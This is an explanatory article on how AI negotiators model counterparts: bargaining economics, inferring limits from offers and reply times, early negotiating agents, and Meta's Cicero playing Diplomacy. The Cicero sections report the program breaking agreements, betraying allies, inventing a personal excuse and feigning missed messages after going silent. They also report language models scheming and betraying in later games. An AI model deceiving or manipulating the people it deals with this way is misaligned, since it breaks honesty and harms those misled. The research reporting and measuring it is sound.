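# How AI negotiators model the people they bargain with, and when this becomes manipulation

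## Reservation prices and the value of knowing them

An AI negotiator is a computer program that bargains on someone's behalf, making and answering offers and deciding when to settle or walk away. Researchers were building such programs well before chatbots, mostly to exchange offers as numbers alone. Language models now let them bargain in ordinary sentences, with other programs or with people. An AI negotiator usually does better if it can estimate what the other side (the counterpart) wants, will accept or will do next. That estimate is a counterpart model, and an offer whose price, timing or wording depends on it is a tailored offer.

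Human bargainers have long tailored their offers too. A rug dealer might glance at a customer's shoes before naming a price, and most people would call that salesmanship. The worry about AI is that a program might assess people far more accurately than any dealer, or assess far more of them, and that at some point this becomes unfair. Judging that worry takes both ethics and an economic account of what a person's limit is worth to whoever knows it and who bears the cost. Economists developed much of that account in the 1980s.

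*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines the reservation price, or limit, as the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. Suppose a seller would accept 20 or more for a bicycle, and a buyer would pay up to 70. The prices from 20 to 70 form the zone of possible agreement. At a price of 60, the buyer's surplus (limit minus price) is 10 and the seller's surplus (price minus limit) is 40. The two surpluses add up to 50 at any price in the zone, so the price only determines how the gain is divided. If the buyer's limit were 15, there would be no zone, and both should walk away. Neither can see the other's limit, so each has to infer it from what the other says, offers and does.

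### One seller and many buyers

Now suppose the seller faces a stream of buyers whose limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each wants one item, and each item costs the seller 20. The seller knows this spread but cannot tell one buyer from another, so it posts a single price p. A fraction (100 − p)/100 of the buyers will pay it, which gives an average profit per buyer of (p − 20)(100 − p)/100. This is largest at p = 60, where 40% of buyers purchase and the seller makes 40 on each sale, for an average of 16 per buyer, including those who don't buy.

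Buyers with limits above 60 keep the difference between their limit and the price, which comes to 8 when averaged over all buyers. Buyers with limits between 20 and 60 get nothing, although each values the item at more than it costs the seller. Those missed trades would have been worth another 8 on the same average.

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) proved in *Optimal Selling Strategies* that a seller who does not know individual limits but can commit to a strategy cannot earn more by haggling than by posting the best firm price. Suppose a seller first asks for 70 and, if the buyer refuses, lowers the price to 50 half of the time and otherwise ends the conversation. A buyer with a limit of 85 gains 15 by accepting 70 but 17.5 on average by refusing, and so refuses. Only buyers with limits of 90 or more accept the first offer. The seller earns 11 per buyer, the average of what firm prices of 50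 and 90 would earn (15 and 7). Haggling of this sort is equivalent to choosing at random among firm prices, so it cannot earn more on average than the best of them. The 16 earned by the best firm price is therefore a fair yardstick for what a seller can earn without knowing individual limits.

If the same seller knew every buyer's limit exactly and could make take-it-or-leave-it offers (single binding offers that the buyer can only accept or refuse), the seller would charge each buyer their full limit, or a penny less, and sell to everyone whose limit exceeds 20. Profit would rise to 32 per buyer, which is the entire available gain, so the buyers would keep none of it.

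Half of the seller's extra 16 is new value from trades that the single price had prevented. The other half used to go to buyers with high limits, because knowledge also shifts the gains towards whoever has it. Buyers can benefit in the same way. If they all knew that the item cost 20 and could each make the final offer, they would pay 20 and keep the entire 32, again with no missed trades. Perfect knowledge is an extreme case. *The limits of price discrimination*, by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, implies that partial knowledge can leave buyers better or worse off than the single price would.

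### Why hidden limits cost trades

When only the buyers' limits are hidden, letting the buyers name the price, instead of having the seller post one, allows every worthwhile sale to go through, though the seller earns nothing. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that no bargaining procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade when both sides' limits are hidden. In its model, one buyer and one seller each know their own limit and see the other's as a random draw from some range. The result holds if the two ranges overlap, every value within them is possible, and both sides take part voluntarily, pursue their own interest and receive no outside subsidy.

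The reason is that both sides can gain by misstating their limits. A buyer with a limit of 70 would like to appear to have a limit of 50, and a seller with a limit of 30 would like to appear to need 45. To make honesty worthwhile, the rules must reward each side for revealing its true limit, and the two rewards together come to more than the trade can fund. When both limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average gain available per pair is about 16.7, and securing every worthwhile trade would take an average outside subsidy of the same amount.

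Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that the best possible procedure in this even case produces a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25. One simple game achieves this: both sides name a price at the same moment, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a limit of 30 asks for 45 and a buyer with a limit of 50 bids about 42, so the deal fails even though a trade would have gained them 20 in total. Nearly half of the pairs who could gain from a trade (7 in 16) fail to make one, but they are the pairs with the least to gain, so the loss is about 16% of the total possible gain.

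The theorem doesn't apply in every case. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with no values in between. A fixed price of 2 then leads to trade whenever both sides can gain from it. The proof also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to the parties however much they have. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible when people are sufficiently averse to risk or when their wealth affects their valuations enough. Still, the general point that keeping limits private can leave both sides worse off holds up well. A good counterpart model can therefore create value as well as capture it, which makes the ethics harder than if it only transferred value from one party to the other.

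### Why knowledge alone is not enough

The seller who earned 32 knew every buyer's limit and could also make take-it-or-leave-it offers, so the profit did not come from knowledge alone. *Posted Prices vs. Haggling* (Myatt and Rasmusen, 2011) points out that the textbook account assumes such offers without stating it. Suppose instead that the seller knows every limit but has to bargain, and that each bargain splits the gain equally. A buyer with a limit of 100 now pays 60, and one with a limit of 40 pays 30. Nobody pays more than the old posted price.

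| Situation | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Lost in missed trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single price of 60 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Limits known, take-it-or-leave-it offers | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Limits known, even split | 16 | 16 | 0 |

With an even split, the seller earns the same as with the single price, and all the value of the recovered trades goes to the buyers. With only 40% of each gain, the seller would make 12.8 and would do better to ignore the limits and post a single price. The exact tie depends on the even spread of limits and the constant cost, and Myatt and Rasmusen show that under other assumptions about these, either approach can earn more. But in every case, knowing the limits helps the seller only if the seller also has some power to hold out for a better price.

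That power comes partly from the rules about who may make offers. If one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse, standard game theory predicts that the proposer gets everything. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) add in *Modeling Bargaining* that real people do not behave this way. Many feel insulted by a low offer and refuse it at their own expense, and experiments tend to end near an even split or a split of two to one. So a program that aims for the worst terms a person would accept has to estimate that person's pride and sense of fairness, as well as what the item is worth to them.

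The other source is patience. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two parties who take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts. Suppose both limits are common knowledge, and delay costs each side something. A gain that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction of the same gain today: a fraction *d*ₛ for the seller and *d*ᵦ for the buyer, where a number near 1 means great patience. The seller, when proposing, offers the buyer just enough to make waiting pointless, and the buyer does the same in turn. If *x* is the seller's share when the seller proposes and *y* the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, then

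1 − *x* = *d*ᵦ*y* and 1 − *y* = *d*ₛ*x*, which gives *x* = (1 − *d*ᵦ)/(1 − *d*ₛ*d*ᵦ).

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, gives a short proof that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it would not carry out. The parties agree in the first round, and delay matters only as a threat.

When the buyer with a limit of 100 bargains with the seller whose cost is 20, the price also depends on how patient each side is, even if their limits and what they know stay the same. Suppose the seller proposes first. If both have a patience of 0.9, the seller gets about 53% of the gain and the price is 62. If the seller is more patient (0.95) and the buyer less so (0.8), the price rises to 87. If those two values are swapped, the price is 37.

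Some evidence from outside the theory suggests that patience works this way. Bergemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Backus and co-authors of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a language model now long out of date, bargain as seller and buyer, with the seller opening. When both knew both limits and were told to close quickly, the seller took about 78% of the gain on the items with the widest zones. Telling them to be patient reduced that to about 63%, in the direction that Rubinstein's formula predicts. When both were again told to close quickly, but only the buyer knew both limits, the seller's share was about half. The experiment covered only one model and one setting.

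A person bargaining with a company's software may well be less able to wait than the company is. A drawn-out negotiation does little harm to a firm with thousands of conversations open at once, but a lot to a tenant who needs a flat by Friday.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People who warn of superhuman AI negotiators can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

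They may mean that the program predicts a person's limit more accurately than a skilled human would. People are not very good at this. In the three studies of *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, negotiators consistently underestimated the size of the bargaining zone, and so overestimated the share of it that they had won. The paper's explanation is that negotiators correct only some of their mistakes. If a buyer's limit is 90, a seller who guesses 60 asks for about 60, gets it and never learns of the error, while a seller who guesses 110 is refused repeatedly and revises the guess. People also tend to be too sure of such guesses, according to *Are You an Overconfident Negotiator?* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. A program could plausibly do better, but testing this requires comparing its estimates with those of experienced people who have the same information.

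A second claim is that the program wins better terms than skilled people do. Better prediction should help, but in Rubinstein's model a bargainer can win through patience alone, and a program may also profit from being consistent. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled each salesperson at an aluminium retailer, using that person's past pricing, and then showed the salespeople their own model's price in real time. Profits rose, even though the models lacked the salespeople's private information about their customers. The gain came from removing day-to-day inconsistencies in each person's pricing. New customers and complex orders still benefited from human involvement, according to Columbia Business School's summary.

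Or the claim may be about scale, meaning that the program does either of these things for millions of people at once, perhaps no better than a decent salesperson would. This can matter even if no single bargain looks remarkable. In the example with limits from 0 to 100, perfect knowledge and full bargaining power earn the seller at most 16 more per buyer, on average, than the posted price does. If a human negotiator's time costs more than 16 per customer, the seller will post a price of 60, which leaves buyers an average gain of 8. Software that negotiates for a few pennies per customer removes this protection for buyers, even if it is no more skilled than the salesperson it replaces.

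## How offers, timing and words reveal a person's limit

A seller who knows nothing about individual buyers can do no better than to set the best firm price. But once a buyer starts to bargain, each offer, delay and remark is a clue to that buyer's limit. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much each clue should change the seller's estimate of the limit.

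Suppose a buyer's limit is either 100 or 70, with equal odds, and the item costs the seller 20. The seller knows from experience that high-limit buyers open with an offer of 60 with probability 0.6, and low-limit buyers with probability 0.2. This buyer opens at 60. Of every 100 buyers, 50 have the high limit and 30 of those open at 60, while only 10 of the 50 low-limit buyers do. So the chance that this buyer has the high limit is

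(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The seller now makes one take-it-or-leave-it ask. An ask of 70 always sells and earns 50. An ask of 100 earns 80, but only high-limit buyers accept it, so it is better when the chance of a high limit is above 50/80, or 0.625.

| What the seller has seen | Chance of high limit | Average profit from asking 70 | Average profit from asking 100 |
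|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 50 | 40 |
| An opening of 60 | 0.75 | 50 | 60 |
| Any other opening | 0.33 | 50 | 27 |

When the seller takes the opening offer into account, the best price to ask of buyers who open at 60 rises from 70 to 100. The seller's average profit over all buyers rises from 50 to 54, but the buyers' average surplus falls by more, from 15 to 6. The difference is due to lost sales, because one buyer in ten has a limit of 70, opens at 60, and walks away when asked for 100. A seller who knew each buyer's limit exactly would have made those sales, so a rough estimate of people's limits can prevent trades that would happen with an exact one.

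Further clues work in the same way. An opening of 60 makes the odds of a high limit 3 to 1. If the buyer then does something that low-limit buyers do twice as often, and the two clues are otherwise unrelated, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, or a chance of 0.6, and the best ask drops back to 70. The arithmetic is easy, but finding out how often each kind of buyer behaves in each way is much harder and requires records of many past bargains.

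### What eBay's records contain

The best-known public records come from Best Offer, an eBay feature that lets buyers respond to a listed price with their own offer. The seller can accept, decline or make a counteroffer. At the time of the records, each side could make up to three offers, and each offer expired after 48 hours. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, analysed about 88 million listings from 2012 and 2013, of which about 25 million attracted an offer. They also released the data, which other researchers later used to train a bargaining agent.

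On average, buyers opened at 61% of the list price. Sellers accepted 33% of these first offers, declined 40% and countered the rest. About 45% of the negotiations ended in a deal, and the average bargained price was 73% of the list price. The records don't include anyone's true limit, so they are better suited to predicting which offers people will accept than to measuring the most they would have paid.

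How far a seller moves early on would help with such predictions. Backus and colleagues looked at negotiations that ended with the seller's answer to a buyer's second offer. Sellers who accepted had already come down by about $13 on a list price of around $120, while those who declined had come down by less than $6 on a higher list price of around $200. Buyers' early concessions were not informative in this way. Backus and colleagues also noticed that each side tended to move in steps of constant size, and suggested that the first few offers might predict the final price quite well.

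It also helps to know who the buyer is. For used goods, the buyer's identity accounted for about 46% of the variation in bargained prices, after a correction for the large number of buyers, compared with 36% for the seller's identity and 32% for the product. For new goods, which have a clearer market price, the three were about equal. A company that remembers how a customer bargained before, or holds the customer's browsing and purchase data, may therefore know a lot before the first offer arrives.

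Bargainers also like to split the difference between the last two offers, and the other side accepts such offers 5 to 10 percentage points more often than the general trend would predict. An exact split can do better than a slightly more generous offer. These patterns do not fit the idea that people simply compare each offer with a private limit. Larsen, Keniston and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the same preference for splitting in seven settings, including house sales, injury claims and rickshaw fares. A program that models only what the item is worth to someone will miss this preference.

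People also send some signals on purpose. *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (Backus and Tadelis, 2020) reports that sellers who listed items at round hundreds of dollars received first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers who listed at nearby prices, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and Tadelis interpret a round price as a signal that the seller is keen to sell and will take less. Sellers who are willing to wait have a reason to avoid round prices, which would bring them lower offers.

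### Signals that people do not mean to send

Even people who choose their offers carefully can reveal something about their limit by how long they take to answer. Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. This takes longer when the options are closer in value. A slower rejection therefore suggests that the offer was closer to acceptable.

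Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, tested this in a laboratory, where they could set the buyers' limits. Buyers sometimes turned down a profitable offer in the hope of a better one. The more they gave up by refusing, the longer they took to refuse. The buyers were students bargaining over vouchers with only seconds to decide, so it was unclear whether the pattern would hold among experienced traders with two days to reply.

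The time a seller takes to answer an offer reveals something about their limit, though less when they reject the offer than when they accept it. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) analysed 1.02 million eBay negotiations. As offers rose from 20% to 100% of the list price, the median time sellers took to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8. As offers rose from almost nothing to 70%, the median time to reject rose from 1.3 hours to 1.8. Sellers who rejected a first offer slowly were also more likely to accept the buyer's second, after allowing for the size of the second offer.

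These records alone could not show that the size of the offer caused the delay. Cotet and colleagues therefore posed as buyers and made 3,586 offers to about 200 sellers of trading cards, varying the amounts more or less at random. Higher offers again brought faster acceptances. The estimated effect on how quickly sellers rejected offers was almost the same size as in the older data, but it was statistically significant only when the researchers counted expired offers as very slow rejections.

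The signal is also much clearer in averages than in individuals. Among 1,127 sellers with at least 50 acceptances or rejections in the data, 69% accepted better offers faster, but only 53% rejected better offers more slowly. Chance would give about 50%. A seller may take three hours to reply because the offer was tempting or because they were asleep. A program that treated one slow reply as strong evidence would often be wrong, but a program could still profit from a weak signal over thousands of negotiations.

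Buyers' reply times are revealing too. They typically took about 3 hours to reject a counteroffer when the seller had moved a tenth of the way towards them, and 5.6 hours when the seller had come all the way. But people seem to make little use of such clues. Cotet and colleagues expected a slow rejection to encourage buyers to try again, and instead found that buyers were more likely to return after a fast one. None of the explanations they tested accounted for this. Software could easily record reply times and may therefore have an advantage, although the study did not test such software.

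In spoken negotiations, tone and rhythm may also carry information. In *Thin Slices of Negotiation*, Curhan and Pentland (2007) recorded 112 business students bargaining in pairs over eight terms of a job package, including salary and holidays. One student in each pair played a vice president and the other a middle manager. From the first five minutes, a computer measured how much each person spoke, how strongly they influenced the other's turn-taking, how much their pitch and volume varied, and how often the two exchanged very short remarks such as "OK?" and "OK!". In the 50 pairs Curhan and Pentland analysed, these measures accounted for 30% of the variation in individual scores.

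Speakers who varied their pitch and volume more tended to get worse results, while their counterparts got better ones. Curhan and Pentland had predicted this, reasoning that an emotional voice can reveal how much someone needs the deal. How the other features related to results depended on the speaker's role. For instance, speaking more was associated with better results for vice presidents but not for middle managers.

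Curhan and Pentland, however, tried to predict who would do well, not to find anyone's limit. The 30% also describes how well the model fitted the 50 pairs it was built from, and a model fitted to so few people usually does worse on new ones.

### Programs that modelled people before language models

Many early negotiating programs estimated the other side's limits, priorities or pattern of concessions, which computer scientists called opponent modelling. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, surveyed work from about 1997 to 2014 and found that most of it relied on a small set of learning techniques. Much of it concerned programs bargaining with each other, which can exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute, whereas two people may exchange only ten. A program facing a person therefore has very little to learn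 from within one negotiation, and usually needs assumptions or data from elsewhere.

*Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* (Lin and Kraus, 2010) reviewed the programs that researchers had tested against people. The one closest to the worked example above was QOAgent, which Lin and co-workers designed for negotiations over several issues. It started with a short list of possible counterpart types, each with its own priorities, and used Bayes' rule after every offer or reply to work out which type fitted best. It reached more agreements and earned higher scores than its human counterparts did. The two sides' combined score was also higher than when people negotiated with each other, so its gains did not come simply at the other side's expense.

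According to a table in Kraus (2016), *Human-Agent Decision-making*, QOAgent did significantly better than people in only one of the two roles it played. KBAgent, a later program that added machine learning, did so in both.

Cliff-Edge, a program by Katz and Kraus, learned from a succession of people. One of its tasks was the ultimatum game, in which one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide a sum of money. After an acceptance, the program offered the next person less, and after a refusal it offered more. It also assumed, with some allowance for exceptions, that any offer above an accepted one would have succeeded and any offer below a refused one would have failed. On average, Cliff-Edge earned more than human players. Katz and Kraus later gave it separate records for men and women so that it could tailor its offers to each group, which raised its earnings further in the laboratory.

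Other programs did less well. AutONA, a trading program, estimated which prices sellers would accept from the prices in earlier negotiations. It did worse than people at first and matched them only after its designers adjusted it. In an experiment by Jonker and colleagues, a program tried to infer its counterpart's priorities from the history of offers. Human buyers did slightly better against it than a program did in the same role, apparently because they pushed it into larger concessions.

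None of the programs in the review used the strategy that game theory recommends for fully rational opponents. In earlier experiments with such strategies, the program kept repeating the same offer, people became frustrated, and many negotiations ended without a deal. Even a crude model of how people behave helped programs negotiate with them. But the comparisons mostly concerned final scores, so they do not show whether any program could estimate a person's limit more accurately than a skilled negotiator. Language models can now also use what people say in free text, which nearly all of these programs ignored.

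### Where the estimates break down

A person may not have a fixed limit to discover. Cotet and colleagues concluded that most eBay sellers weigh up offers as they arrive, without a cut-off set in advance. About 62% had not set an automatic threshold for accepting or rejecting offers, although eBay lets them do so. Many were less willing to accept an offer when more people were watching the item, and more willing the longer it had gone unsold. For people like this, a program can at most estimate the chance that they will accept a given price today.

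People's behaviour may also depend on whether a human or a computer makes the offer. Lin and Kraus cite an experiment by Sanfey in which people refused unfair offers from other humans significantly more often than those from a computer. A model trained on human bargaining may therefore misjudge how people will respond to a machine.

Buyers can also bluff to hide their limits. In the worked example, high-limit buyers who open at 60 keep nothing, while those who open differently pay 70 and keep 30. If high-limit buyers realised this, they would open at 60 less often. Once fewer than a third of them opened at 60, asking 100 in response would no longer make sense. For a seller who still relied on the old figures, the extra money from high-limit buyers would not make up for the lost sales to low-limit buyers.

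In some conditions, people adjust their behavior when they know they are being watched. In Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments, buyers rejected offers faster when they knew their response times were visible, according to the University of Birmingham's *Taking time to seal a deal reveals insights into online buyers*. A program trained on unobserved buyers would infer low limits from those quick refusals, and might offer a lower price than it needed to.

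## Cicero: predicting human players in Diplomacy

Most early negotiating programs ignored what people wrote in free text. In 2022 a research team at Meta published Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy and negotiated in ordinary English with people who did not know it was a program. The game has no prices, but players do well by predicting what others will do and which proposals they will accept. Cicero is a well-documented case of a program that uses conversation to model the people it negotiates with and acts on that model.

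In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Evenly matched units block each other, so a player can rarely advance unless a neighbour orders a unit to support the attack. Promises are not binding. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright, but most games end before that and the players share the score.

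### One turn, step by step

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England. Both would gain by disengaging. Cicero has proposed a truce, England has replied, and Cicero now has to predict what England will do.

Cicero starts from a model of human play. The Meta team trained a neural network on online games, about 40,000 of which included dialogue, totaling some 12.9 million messages. The network assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might submit, given the board, the recent moves and the conversation so far.

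A network that only imitates people is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the network put a 94% probability on England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the network now put 85% on Belgium. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement. The network had learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both.

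Cicero corrects for this by taking into account how good each action would be for the player concerned. A second network estimates the final score that each player can expect from a position. The planning rule, called piKL, then combines habit and self-interest:

*P*(*a*) ∝ *h*(*a*) × exp(*v*(*a*)/λ)

The predicted probability of an action *a* is proportional to *h*(*a*), its probability under the model of human play, times an exponential factor that grows with *v*(*a*), the action's value to the player. The number λ sets how closely the prediction follows the model of human play.

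Suppose the human model predicts that England will attack with probability 0.8 and retreat with probability 0.2, but attacking is worth 1 to England and retreating is worth 2. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × *e*¹ = 2.17 and 0.2 × *e*² = 1.48, so the probabilities become about 0.60 and 0.40. At λ = 0.25, the weights are 0.8 × *e*⁴ = 43.7 and 0.2 × *e*⁸ = 596, so the probabilities become about 0.07 and 0.93. With a very large λ, the probabilities would stay close to 0.8 and 0.2.

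Cicero measures value as a share of the final score, so its λ values are much smaller than these. To allow for different kinds of people, it draws λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, which it then adjusts to the situation. If retreating is worth one percentage point more of the final score than attacking, that advantage multiplies the odds of a retreat by about 22,000 at λ = 0.001, but by only 1.03 at λ = 0.3.

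The value of an attack also depends on what France does, so Cicero runs the calculation 256 times for each opponent, updating both sides' predicted moves as it goes. It treats each opponent separately because conversations are private, so Italy cannot react to what France and England have agreed.

In the example, if England accepts the truce, Cicero predicts a retreat with 85% probability and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that France cannot be trusted, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability, attacks Edinburgh with its fleet and leaves its armies on the coast to defend. If England agrees to leave only if France also vacates Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because withdrawing both would leave it too exposed.

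Cicero then chooses its own orders by picking those with the highest expected score against the predicted moves, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has said. It also chooses which orders to request from the player it is talking to. From the orders that look reasonably likely under both the human model and the planning rule, it picks whichever is best for Cicero. The request is therefore close to an offer tailored to what that player might plausibly accept.

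The two sets of orders together form what the Meta team calls an intent. A language model writes candidate messages to match it, and a series of filters removes the bad ones. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and another check screens for messages that contradict the intent. A further filter predicts how each of eight candidates would change the recipient's moves and, as a result, Cicero's expected score. When the expected scores differ enough, Cicero drops the three lowest-scoring messages and picks at random from the rest. Diplomacy experts only modestly favored messages that passed this filter over ones that failed it. When they had a preference, they chose the passing message 62% of the time.

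Cicero recalculates its intent whenever it sends or receives a message. When the negotiating time runs out, it plays the latest orders.

### Why Cicero needed a model of people

A chess program can become very strong by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play training leads to a strategy that does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is, so the program does not need a model of people.

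That guarantee fails when players need allies. There may be countless workable conventions for cooperating. People use only a few of them, and copies of a program may settle on others. Language is the clearest case, since nothing in training steers copies that learn to communicate only with each other toward English.

A program trained only by self-play can do poorly with people even when players can't send messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament of Diplomacy without messages. Sixty-two people took part, and each game included one program. One of the programs, DORA, had learned entirely from self-play and was superhuman at a two-player version of the game. Against people in the tournament, it averaged 13% of the score, slightly less than an equal one-seventh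 share (14.3%), and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

Two versions of another program, Diplodocus, averaged 26% and 27% and ranked third and first. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, but its lead over DORA was large. Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but it used a form of the planning rule to stay close to human play throughout. An agent that only started by imitating people, then trained by ordinary self-play, drifted away from human conventions and became worse at predicting people's moves. Cicero's value estimates come from self-play that was kept close to human play by a method similar to Diplodocus's.

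### Forty games against people

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games stopped at a fixed date. The score was then divided in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each player held, so a player with 10 centres facing six players with 4 each would get 100/196, or 51%.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so Cicero scored about 1.8 times that. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The top player in that group averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero was clearly a strong player, but these results don't show that it was superhuman.

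The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but until the study was over, nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were playing against a program. Brown and colleagues explain that in earlier experiments some players had tried to identify the program to attack it. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed Cicero, though one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards. The short turns may have made Cicero harder to detect, since people also make odd remarks when they are in a hurry.

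The score also reflects both tactics and negotiation, so a program that moved its armies brilliantly but negotiated poorly could still do well. One comparison in the supplementary materials partly separates the two by counting how often one player supported another's move and the other player actually made it. Cicero averaged 2.6 such supports per game, compared with 2.1 for the orders it would have given before any conversation, so talking did help it coordinate. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

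### The dispute over honesty

The Meta team described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The claim rests mainly on the design, since Cicero writes its messages to match the orders it plans to play. When the team built the model that links messages to orders, it also left out the 5% of turns in which players were most likely to have lied.

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the published transcripts and reached the opposite view. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some end other than telling the truth. This definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to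 attack. In the same game, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another example, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute technical failure, it explained its absence to another player by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design allows it to break promises. The intent behind a message contains Cicero's planned orders for the current turn only. For later turns, it contains the orders a human player would probably give, so a promise about next year is based more on what people usually do than on Cicero's own plans. Cicero also replans after every message and is not required to keep its promises, so a message that was accurate when sent can become false a minute later. The check for contradictions caught only about 65% of them in a test. But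 Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, because the agreement with Germany came before the promise to England.

The girlfriend remark misled the other player, but it looks more like imitation than strategy. Players chat about their lives in the training data, and the language model invented similar remarks often enough that the Meta team blocked about a hundred words and phrases to reduce them.

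Cicero could also mislead people by saying nothing. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, describes this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero was about to betray someone, the filters tended to reject every honest message as strategically harmful, so it went quiet. If it still needed that player the next turn, it would often start by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from people who use it after a silence. By then Cicero had already gained from the move, and players often accepted the excuse and continued to cooperate.

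These cases refute any claim that Cicero never deceived anyone. But they are selected examples, so they do not show how often Cicero deceived players or whether human players did so more often.

### Counting lies and persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure both. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the players knew they faced a program, but not which seats it held. They entered their planned orders before each round of talks, and marked both their own lies and the incoming messages they thought were lies. A separate program translated the messages into specific promised or suggested moves, which the researchers compared with the final orders.

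A commitment counted as broken if a player promised a move and then did not make it. A player counted as persuaded if they made a move that someone else had suggested and that they had not originally planned.

| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that recipients took for lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

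By this count Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions were unreliable. Players marked 45 of their messages to other people as lies, and the recipients spotted only five. People lied more to Cicero than to each other, in 273 messages.

The figures for broken commitments are rough. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed about 29% of the real ones. It also looked only for specific moves, so it could miss a false offer of an alliance or a vague promise of protection like the one in the North Sea example. Wongkamjan and colleagues and Park and colleagues can therefore both be right, because Cicero may have broken fewer specific promises than people do while still misleading them in broader ways.

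The measure of persuasion was more reliable, as about 81% of the cases it flagged were real. People and Cicero attempted persuasion in a similar share of their messages (around 8%), but people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero when the recipient was human. Some of this gap may reflect distrust of machines, since players became good at telling which seats Cicero held. Cicero may have been more persuasive in Meta's own 40 games, where nobody knew which seats it held.

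Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games by chance. Average supply centres are more informative, and Cicero had more than the human players with each of the seven powers. The gap was widest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and very small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much of this strength came from talking. They had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which was too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This suggests that tactics won most of Cicero's games, though talk may matter more against people than against other copies.

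### Language models at the same table

Cicero needed special training and a purpose-built planner, but by 2025 general-purpose language models could play the full game without either. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board and had each play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 did best. The models also made promises, schemed and betrayed allies without any training for the game.

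o3 beat Kimi-K2 by a clear margin in games without messages, but the two were nearly level when players could exchange messages. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

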